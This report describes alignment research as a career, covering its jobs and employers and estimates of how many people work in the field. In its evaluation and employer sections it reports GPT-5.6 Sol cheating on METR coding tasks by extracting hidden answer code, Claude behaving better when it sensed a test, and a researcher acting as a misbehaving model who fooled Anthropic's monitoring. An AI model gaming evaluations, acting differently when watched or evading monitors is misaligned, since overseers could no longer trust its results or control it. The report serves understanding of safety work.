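# Alignment research as a profession: who does it, who employs them, and how the field has grown since 2020

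## What alignment researchers do and who employs them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models on large amounts of text and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere. When DeepMind, Google's AI company, recruited for its alignment team some years ago, it described the failure to avoid as a system that "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers".

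Alignment is one part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and governance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats these parts separately in its plans. Security means preventing theft or sabotage of the models, safeguards means preventing people from using them dangerously, alignment means keeping the models from causing harm of their own accord, and policy means proposing rules for the whole industry. Technical AI safety is the research and engineering side of the field. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that direct how people develop and use AI. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful or useful, and it is the main business of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

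### Three jobs

An interpretability researcher tries to explain a language model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. The researcher looks for "features", patterns in the model's internal numbers that respond to one recognisable concept, and then for "circuits", groups of features that together produce an answer. Anthropic tells applicants that its interpretability team has found millions of features in one of its commercial models and traced circuits in another to study how the model plans and whether its written reasoning matches what it computes.

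When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because of that. Interpretability researchers found internal patterns that tracked the idea of being tested and suppressed them while the model ran. In some settings, the model then misbehaved more. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of another interpretability team said this project had influenced how that team now chooses its work.

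Evaluators measure what a model can do, often just before its release. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

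The calculation is routine, but this time the scoring was not. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon under three ways of treating such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
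| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and deciding how far to trust such numbers is a good part of an evaluator's job. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

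The third job is to put a safety method into a product. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants. Engineers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model until its answers score well with the predictor. To teach refusals, they include requests for help with something dangerous and reward the answer that declines. They then have to check whether the model complies when a user disguises a dangerous request, and whether it refuses ordinary questions, such as those from a chemistry student. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI looked for weaknesses with human red teamers, who try to break the safeguards, and with large-scale automated tests. OpenAI said it aimed to resist determined misuse without broadly limiting legitimate work.

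Alignment researchers now supervise AI agents as part of their work. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) recruit for the Google DeepMind team that works on the most severe risks from advanced AI. They allow coding agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asks applicants to show that they can direct AI agents and check the quality of their output.

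### Six kinds of employer

Frontier labs offer researchers the most resources. Farquhar and Shah list access to the newest models, knowledge of how the company made them, and substantial computing power. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, adds the scientific argument that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Labs also tend to pay the most, often partly in shares. But researchers there give up some independence, because their employer has a say in what they publish and a commercial interest in what they find. Anthropic also concedes that research done for safety's sake could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Farquhar and Shah say that they often have ideas for projects that would gain little from being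 done inside a lab, and they encourage colleagues to advise outsiders on them.

Nonprofits can choose questions that no company would pay for, and they can criticise companies, up to a point. METR is funded by donations. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free usage. For a study in early 2026, METR worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

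Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's alignment and safety team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that outside evaluators can build up detailed knowledge without the biases that affect company staff. But their independence may be limited when they need the company's permission to examine its models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It also says the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

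Government AI institutes test models and study their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, offers recruits ample computing power, access to several companies' models before release, and freedom from product pressure. One project described in its job advertisement compares how easily outsiders can monitor the written reasoning of models from different labs. A single lab would struggle to do that, because competitors have little reason to show each other their models' raw reasoning. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the institute expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for the advertised post. At the top of the scale, the base salary is only £71,525 and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest, which suggests how far normal civil service pay falls short of what these researchers can earn.

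Universities offer tenure, a permanent post that protects professors who study unfashionable subjects or annoy a company. They also give professors students to work with. They seldom have the computing power to train a large model, and their researchers often work with models whose weights anyone can download.

Safety start-ups sell products or services related to their research, such as interpretability tools (Goodfire) or security testing (Gray Swan). Staff get a salary and shares and work in a small team, but their research has to lead to something customers will buy, and the company may fail.

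Self-employed researchers live on grants, often for several months at a time. They choose their own topics, but they have no employer to provide computers or colleagues, and no guarantee of income after a grant ends.

### The field in 2020

In 2020 a reader could keep up with much of the field through one newsletter. Its founder, Rohin Shah, was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He also surveyed the research of the preceding years in a talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, and left for DeepMind soon afterwards.

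OpenAI and DeepMind had small safety teams. At OpenAI, researchers used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, an early form of the method that later shaped ChatGPT. They noticed that the model had learned its human judges' preference for longer summaries. DeepMind's researchers collected cases of "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what was intended.

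The university centres were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Oxford and Cambridge centres also studied other threats, such as pandemics. The oldest nonprofit was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, which worked on the mathematical theory of agents. MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, more than four times the Berkeley centre's $1.65 million. It kept most of its results private, and that December it announced that its main line of research since 2017 had not made much progress. No government yet had an institute for testing frontier models.

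The main changes in the kinds of employer since then:

- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. Two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, begin work.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and RLHF reaches a mass market.
- March 2023: The group that later becomes METR reports on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude.
- November 2023: The British government launches its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announces one of its own.
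- April 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- May 2024: OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it.
- February 2025: The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- May 2026: METR publishes its first Frontier Risk Report, on the internal models of four companies.
- August to October 2026: METR carries out another risk assessment exercise.

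### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A researcher at a frontier lab who makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is doing alignment work by the definition above, because the model now does more of what its users intend. The same work also improves the product and lets the model complete tasks it used to fail at. The lab could reasonably list this person under alignment, product or capabilities.

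People in the field have argued over whether RLHF is safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic sorts its own research into three areas. Capabilities work makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work, and includes interpretability. Anthropic acknowledges the debate and argues that RLHF was safety research because later safety methods grew out of it. The company is not a neutral judge, since it sells a product that depends on the technique.

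Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that engineers who have worked on RLHF will know how to implement later, quite different alignment proposals, whereas a field that shunned everything useful might end up avoiding engineering altogether. His critics replied that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought this effect was small because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that all the leading labs have since adopted RLHF, probably because competition required it. Their adoption shows that the method is commercially valuable, but it does not settle Christiano's point about what would have happened without it.

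A sharper definition only partly helps to separate alignment from capabilities research. A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, an online discussion, defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do what its designer intended, but notes that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company, alignment becomes a small part of capabilities research. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety almost always speed up AI development. Even interpretability can do so, since developers who understand a model better can improve it faster.

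People who count alignment researchers therefore tend to go by team names, but labs name their teams differently. Anthropic lists alignment, interpretability and its Frontier Red Team separately, so a count of its "alignment" staff could leave out the people who study the model's internals. In 2024, Google DeepMind put interpretability inside its AGI Safety and Alignment team, alongside Gemini Safety, a separate team that does safety training for the company's main models. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page, part of a survey of the field, is broader still, with a list of the company's safety teams that ranges from interpretability to a group whose tasks include banning accounts.

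*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety (two half-time workers make one) and another 10 in governance, so the company's total is 30 or 40 depending on whether governance is included. The 30 covers teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Including every engineer who trains Gemini to refuse dangerous requests would raise the number, and excluding the staff who test for dangerous capabilities would lower it. A reader of the analysis disputed the 30 and put the company's safety team at more than 40.

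## Counting organisations and their staff

The figure of 30 for Google DeepMind comes from an attempt to count the whole field, organisation by organisation. Stephen McAleese first tried this in 2022 and estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 100 in other safety work, such as governance and advocacy. His September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated about 600 technical FTEs and 500 in other safety work. Both counts rely on one person's judgement of many organisations, a lot of which don't say how many of their staff work on safety.

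### How McAleese counted

For the 2022 count, McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, with a lower and an upper bound. He trusted web pages that named an organisation's researchers most, then answers from people who worked there, then publications, then LinkedIn. DeepMind tags some of its papers as safety work, so he counted their distinct authors. He had to sort OpenAI's papers by hand. He estimated that Redwood Research had 12 researchers, with a range of 10 to 20, and that Anthropic had 15, with a range of 5 to 40, though he noted low confidence in the Anthropic estimate.

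Researchers without an employer were harder to count. McAleese first added a group of people who wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, but a reader pointed out that most of the leading authors there already worked for organisations on the list. He then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and kept about 80 independent researchers, people in training programmes and graduate students who had no other entry. They made up 29% of his technical total of 277, which he rounded to 300.

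He also gave a range of 99 to 558 for that total by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If his errors were independent, this range is too wide, because the high and low guesses would partly cancel out. But if he drew the boundary of safety research in the wrong place, every row would be wrong in the same direction, and a range that wide would be reasonable.

In 2025 McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and reports what it finds, to look for organisations, and then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". This time he gave no ranges and dropped the row for unaffiliated researchers. The technical table lists only two people as individuals.

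The text and tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* differ slightly. The technical rows add up to 629 FTEs, matching the text, or 604 without three groups marked in the table as closed in 2024. The line below the table still gives 645, a total from before a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table has 45 and 489. McAleese seems to have revised the text after publication without updating the tables. These gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the individual rows.

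The 604 active technical FTEs divide as follows:

| Category | FTEs | Organisations | Largest entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 15 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 122 | 10 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 100 | 3 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14 | OpenAI (15) |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 3 | David Krueger's research group (15) |
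| AI security | 21 | 5 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| Everything else | 60 | 16 | Redwood Research (10) |

The table assigns each organisation a single category, so it can't show how many people work on a given topic. All 40 people at Anthropic are counted as interpretability researchers, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is listed under "miscellaneous".

The four frontier labs on the list (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) account for only 90 FTEs, or 15% of the total. University groups have about 130. Another 83 are at organisations that mainly train or host other researchers, such as the mentoring programme MATS and Constellation, a research centre with shared offices. Of the 66 active organisations, 38 have five people or fewer, so miscounting a typical one by two or three people would be an error of half or more.

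### Three years, several growth rates

McAleese hadn't counted staff in every year, so to draw a growth curve he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it started. The exponential curves he fitted to the resulting points, from 2010 to 2025, rise by 24% a year for technical organisations and 21% for technical FTEs.

At 21% a year the field doubles in about 3.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21). Yet the headline figures doubled in three years, from 300 to 600, which takes growth of 26% a year, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. The 21% summarises fifteen years of partly assumed history, while the 26% compares two counts that used different lists. Other calculations from McAleese's tables spread the answer much further:

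| Basis for technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline figures | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| The same counts before rounding | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| 2025 list, with staff constant since each founding | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2025 list, with steady growth from one person at each founding | about 160 | 604 | roughly 55% |
| Only the 17 surviving organisations named in both counts | 167 | 223 | 10% |

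Assuming that each organisation's staff stayed constant makes recent growth look too slow. This gives a figure of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in 2021, its first year, although McAleese found about 15 there a year later. Assuming that each organisation grew steadily from one person makes recent growth look too fast, since it puts the whole field at about 160 in 2022, when McAleese counted 277.

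The constant-staff rule distorts the early years even more. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people then worked on catastrophic risks from AI, while McAleese's curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high, because under the rule DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it started. Between 2010 and 2025 the total rises from 50 to 604, or 18% a year. If DeepMind had begun with one safety researcher, the total would have started at 21 and grown by 25% a year.

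Some of the apparent growth also comes from McAleese finding more organisations. Of the 604 FTEs in 2025, 223 were at the 17 organisations named in both counts, and 238 were at organisations that started in 2023 or later, including the UK institute, METR and Goodfire. The other 143 were at organisations that existed in 2022 but had no row in the technical table then, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Some of those people may have been among the 80 unaffiliated researchers counted in 2022, but others were missing from that year's count.

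New employers therefore account for much more of the increase than the old ones do. Among the 17, Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10 and OpenAI from 20 to 15. These individual figures are too rough to prove that a particular group shrank. McAleese revised his 2022 figure for the Berkeley centre after publishing it.

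The number of technical staff probably grew by 16% to 30% a year between the two counts. The lower rate understates growth because it relies on 2022 staff numbers that are too high for young organisations, while the higher rate counts some newly listed researchers as new hires. The second count also leaves out nearly all unaffiliated researchers, which lowers measured growth.

McAleese could also check a forecast he made in 2022, when he fitted a curve that rose by 28% a year, assuming that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing. The curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later found. Part of the gap arose because he had fitted the curve to an earlier table that added up to 237 people. Growth of 28% a year from his final figure of 277 would have given about 580, which is close to 604 partly because his 2025 list was longer.

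The non-technical figures are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a straight line to them and reports growth of roughly 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time instead of staying at one rate. The headline rise from 100 to 500 people would require growth of 71% a year.

Most of that rise can't be real growth. In the 2025 table, 294 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations that existed by 2022, when McAleese counted 86 people in total. Some of these organisations grew, but he also included more types of organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society, appear only in the second count, with 15 FTEs each. As further evidence of growth, McAleese notes that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.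 More people now describe their work that way, but some of them may have been doing it before the label became popular.

### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. McAleese replied that he had estimated the size of the labs' safety teams partly from the companies' research agendas and papers. He accepted that he might have undercounted because the companies had been growing quickly. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the labs' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would still be a few hundred people rather than 90.

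A larger gap is that the count misses people outside the listed organisations. One reader, who works on technical safety at a university, said the post measures the number of people at AI safety organisations. A professor in an ordinary computer science department who studies only safety may be missing. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between routine performance tests and new alignment methods. His count leaves this researcher out, though an FTE count should include half of their time. The same reader suggested searching Chinese research institutes. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

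Publication figures suggest that these omissions are large. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold rise. Over the same five years, McAleese's table with constant staff shows technical FTEs growing about fourfold, from 154 to 604. Researchers may have become more productive, and the conferences accepted far more papers overall, but the main reason for the gap is probably that many people who now publish on safety are employed in places the list doesn't cover.

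The 2025 table also overcounts some organisations. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, 25 non-technical FTEs. A reader who works there said that its research spans ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerns the governance of very powerful AI. That would be about six people, close to the four McAleese listed in 2022. He offered to lower the figure, but the table still has 25. The European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry with 50 FTEs, has the same problem because it oversees the whole of the EU's AI Act. The table also lists 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic, an omission McAleese said he would correct.

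A reader pointed out that McAleese had revised his estimate of the field's size in 2016, from fewer than 50 technical researchers in his 2022 count to more than 100 in his 2025 count. The reader suspected that McAleese finds some safety researchers only after they have been working for years, and that the 2025 count had therefore missed people too. On this reasoning, the true number in 2025 would have been 50% to 100% higher than his count, or between 900 and 1,200.

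McAleese gave two reasons for the revision. He had listed more organisations, which supports the reader's suspicion. He had also switched from the steady-growth assumption to the constant-staff one, which raises every past figure without any new evidence. The added organisations alone still justify a fairly large correction. Those he could have listed in 2022 but omitted account for 143 FTEs, about half of his total for that year. This supports the low end of the reader's range, or somewhat less, because those organisations may have been smaller in 2022 and a few of their staff may have been in the unaffiliated row.

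### Other estimates of the field's size

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a much quicker estimate in 2022. He multiplied about ten safety groups by about ten researchers each and got 100, up from about 30 in 2017. After McAleese's first count, Todd raised his estimate to 300, which he said was more likely too high than too low. Other estimates from around that time were also lower than McAleese's: about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022.

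80,000 Hours itself took a more elaborate approach in December 2022, when it raised its estimate of the people working directly to prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe from 300 to 400. It combined three sets of figures:

| Basis | Technical | Governance and strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff listed in the AI Watch database | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted, which includes a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
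| McAleese's 2022 count, with small changes | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | about 312 | about 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and one high figure raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two means add up to about 420, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The technical figures differ by a factor of three, and only the highest makes a serious allowance for academics. The combined estimate also isn't an independent check on McAleese's count, because that count is one of its inputs. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so that estimate is extremely uncertain.

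In March 2024, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had updated the figure of 400. McAleese replied that his model of 28% annual growth could be extended to the whole field, which gives about 580 people after eighteen months. He added that the true number could be much higher, because he suspected academic safety research had grown faster than the new nonprofits.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites McAleese's figure of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, but doesn't show how it reached that number. Its estimate also includes people who work on dangers other than power-seeking AI, so the gap between the two figures comes partly from this wider scope and partly from people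 missing from McAleese's count.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* divides a year's technical work into about 70 research agendas and gives a rough number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of them. It lists 100 to 200 for attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, 1 to 10 for each of several theoretical agendas, and 5 to 50 for "control", which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be hostile. A range as wide as 5 to 50 shows only that a topic is neither deserted nor crowded. The reviewers say that they spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the topics.

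The ranges add up to roughly 1,100 to 2,900 FTEs, but this total counts some researchers two or three times because, according to the review's *Methodology*, the same people and work can appear under several agendas. It also leaves people out, because the entries for the labs and some of the largest agendas, such as the routine training that companies use to make models behave, have no staff figures. The review relies on public information and excludes policy and misuse. Its ranges are more useful for comparing topics than for estimating the size of the field.

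Two later sources give growth rates close to McAleese's. The *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) says that "deployed research talent" grows by 25% a year. Neither does much to confirm McAleese's estimate, because the *Methodology* page doesn't show how the 20% was derived, and the 2025 article links to McAleese's post, so its figure may not be independent. The article also says that applications to become a MATS fellow grow by 80% a year, which suggests that interest in the work has been growing much faster than the number of jobs.

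No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026. If McAleese's count of 604 grew by 21% to 30% a year, there would be about 760 to 830 technical FTEs by December 2026, using his narrow definition. This extrapolation doesn't account for sudden changes in hiring, and it provides little information about newcomers at a time when fellowships expect to train more than 2,000 people in a single year.

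### Whether capabilities staff grew faster

One reader of McAleese's post thought that his figure of 21% annual growth compared badly with growth in the number of people making AI more capable, which seemed to be 30% to 40% a year. The evidence came from an 80,000 Hours article now titled *Will we have AGI by 2030?* OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period, and the number of machine-learning papers published each year had been doubling roughly every two years.

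The arithmetic itself is sound. A tripling between some point in 2021 and March 2025 is growth of 30% to 40% a year, depending on the starting month, and a doubling every two years is 41% a year. OpenAI's tenfold rise is roughly 74% to 103% a year, far above the reader's range.

It is less clear what these numbers measure. A company's total staff includes salespeople, lawyers and its own safety researchers, and a firm that starts selling a popular product has to hire many people who do not work on training models. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to define the workforce that advances capabilities. Its source for the doubling of papers dates from 2022, so that rate describes the years before ChatGPT.

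The comparison also measures capabilities growth by company payrolls and papers, but safety growth by McAleese's reconstructed staff numbers. If papers are used for both, the result reverses. *Whose Safety?* found that safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so safety papers multiplied much faster than machine-learning papers in general. If staff numbers are used for both, the plausible range for technical safety (16% to 30%) is below the 30% to 40% for the companies, but both ranges are too uncertain to establish more than a modest difference. The claim that capabilities staff grew faster is probably true of the largest companies, but nobody has shown it for the research workforce as a whole.

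The difference in size is much easier to establish, although it too depends on definitions. In 2022 Todd put the number of capabilities researchers at more than 100,000. McAleese thought the figure should be far lower, because he would include only people who advance the state of the art. In 2026 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used a broader definition that included everyone who designs, trains, fine-tunes, scales or deploys AI systems. It estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States did such work in March 2026, or roughly 860 for every technical safety FTE that McAleese had counted worldwide. Many of them adapt existing models for ordinary businesses, so the ratio overstates the imbalance at the frontier. But OpenAI alone added about 2,700 employees of all kinds between 2021 and March 2025, while technical safety, by McAleese's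 two counts, added about 330 worldwide in three years.

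## How many people the labs assign to safety

McAleese's figures for the frontier labs' safety teams are guesses. The labs could provide numbers from their own records, but they declined when the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for them in early 2026. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which estimated the numbers from public information.

Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The four companies had an estimated 11,000 or more employees, so at most 3.4% of their staff worked on safety full time. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Olson's column, reprinted in the Indian newspaper Mint, does not break down the other 254 by company.

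### How Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff who do safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, counting people who align models with human values, keep AI systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, through which companies pay people to report flaws. These participants are often outsiders, so the 3.4% may include some people who aren't employees.

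Other features of the method lower the count, because a crawler easily misses people who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety. Olson calls the result a rough approximation and expects that it leaves out some relevant staff.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks", and that safety was embedded across its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

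Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable. If safety work is spread over many teams, no single list of safety staff exists. But a company that calls an estimate materially too low must have some idea of a better one, and it could publish a range along with its definition of safety staff. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, they would still make up less than 7% of the total. To reach 10%, the four labs would need about 1,100 safety staff, three times as many as Glass.ai found.

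A low percentage doesn't prove neglect, since the 11,000 include all kinds of staff. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84-page set of guidelines for Claude's behaviour, and that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Olson uses these examples to argue that companies get a lot of public credit for work that occupies very few of their people, but they also suggest that headcount is a poor measure of what a team achieves.

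### What the definition does to the field total

McAleese's 2025 count gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 85 technical FTEs together. Putting the Glass.ai figure in their place makes the technical field almost half as large again:

| | McAleese's 2025 count | With the Glass.ai figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These labs | 85 | 373 |
| All other organisations | 519 | 519 |
| Total | 604 | 892 |
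| Labs' share of the total | 14% | 42% |

The total of 892 combines counts based on two definitions. Glass.ai's 373 includes people who work on security and on users' mental health, while McAleese's 519 comes from a list of organisations that do or support technical AI safety research. Using Glass.ai's definition throughout would require adding everyone who does similar work at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and many smaller companies. The people in the 373 who do other kinds of safety work would not count under McAleese's definition, but Olson doesn't give the breakdown by type of job needed to remove them.

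The two counts also differ in smaller ways. Glass.ai's 373 people include staff at xAI, which was not among the frontier labs in McAleese's technical table. They may also include governance staff, whom McAleese listed separately. If so, using Glass.ai's figure in McAleese's total for the whole field, technical and non-technical, would replace 105 FTEs, 20 of them in governance, and raise the total from 1,093 to 1,361. Glass.ai also counted people rather than FTEs, about half a year later than McAleese.

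The mixture would badly distort any growth rate. Annual growth from McAleese's unrounded 2022 count would come out at 48% instead of 30%, mostly because the second year's count would include other kinds of work.

Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is three times McAleese's 40. Its figure for the other companies is more than five times McAleese's, 254 compared with 45, although an unknown number of the 254 work at xAI. McAleese may have undercounted the labs, and Glass.ai's definition includes many jobs that few people would call alignment research, so the number of people who do technical safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is probably between 85 and 373.

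### What the labs were hiring for

Job postings give some evidence of hiring priorities at labs that won't publish staff numbers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles that leading labs had open in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

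| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related work | 31% (17% a year earlier) | 28% (18% a year earlier) |
| Jobs helping customers adopt AI | 11% (5% a year earlier) | 17% (11% a year earlier) |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising more than twice as many jobs for people who help customers adopt its products as for researchers. Google DeepMind had few sales roles because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models, so its mix of vacancies isn't comparable to OpenAI's.

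Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety roles, but their numbers imply a rough upper limit for OpenAI. The company's 21 open roles for its chip project made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total. Research roles made up 7% of listings, or about 50. Those 50 would include all of OpenAI's advertised safety research posts, unless the study classified some of them as engineering or security.

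Job openings show what staff a company wants to add, but they are weak evidence of the staff it already has. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. The 12% and 7% therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion of researchers on the payroll, or be compared with Glass.ai's 3.4%.

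The rise in sales' share of open roles doesn't show that the labs cut back on research hiring either. Suppose that Anthropic had 100 open roles a year earlier, 17 of them in sales. Adding 20 sales roles and keeping the other 83 would raise the sales share from 17% to 31%, the reported change, without cutting any research roles.

Job postings are better for spotting new projects. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 roles at OpenAI for a consumer device, nine robotics roles at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic teams that build simulated environments for training models on new capabilities. If a lab started a large new safety team, its postings would probably also include a cluster of unfamiliar job titles.

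### Computing power spent on safety

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab allocates its computing power. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

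News reports disagree about what the second number, 12%, measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with Soni that 12% of the computing for AI-driven research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing, which would not show how much of that 12% went to safety. Soni's reading is more likely to be right because several outlets reported it.

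On that reading, safety received a larger share of the computing in Anthropic's AI-driven research than in the rest of its research. Its share of the rest must have been below 6%, since the overall figure is an average of the two parts. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the computing, safety would have had 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest.

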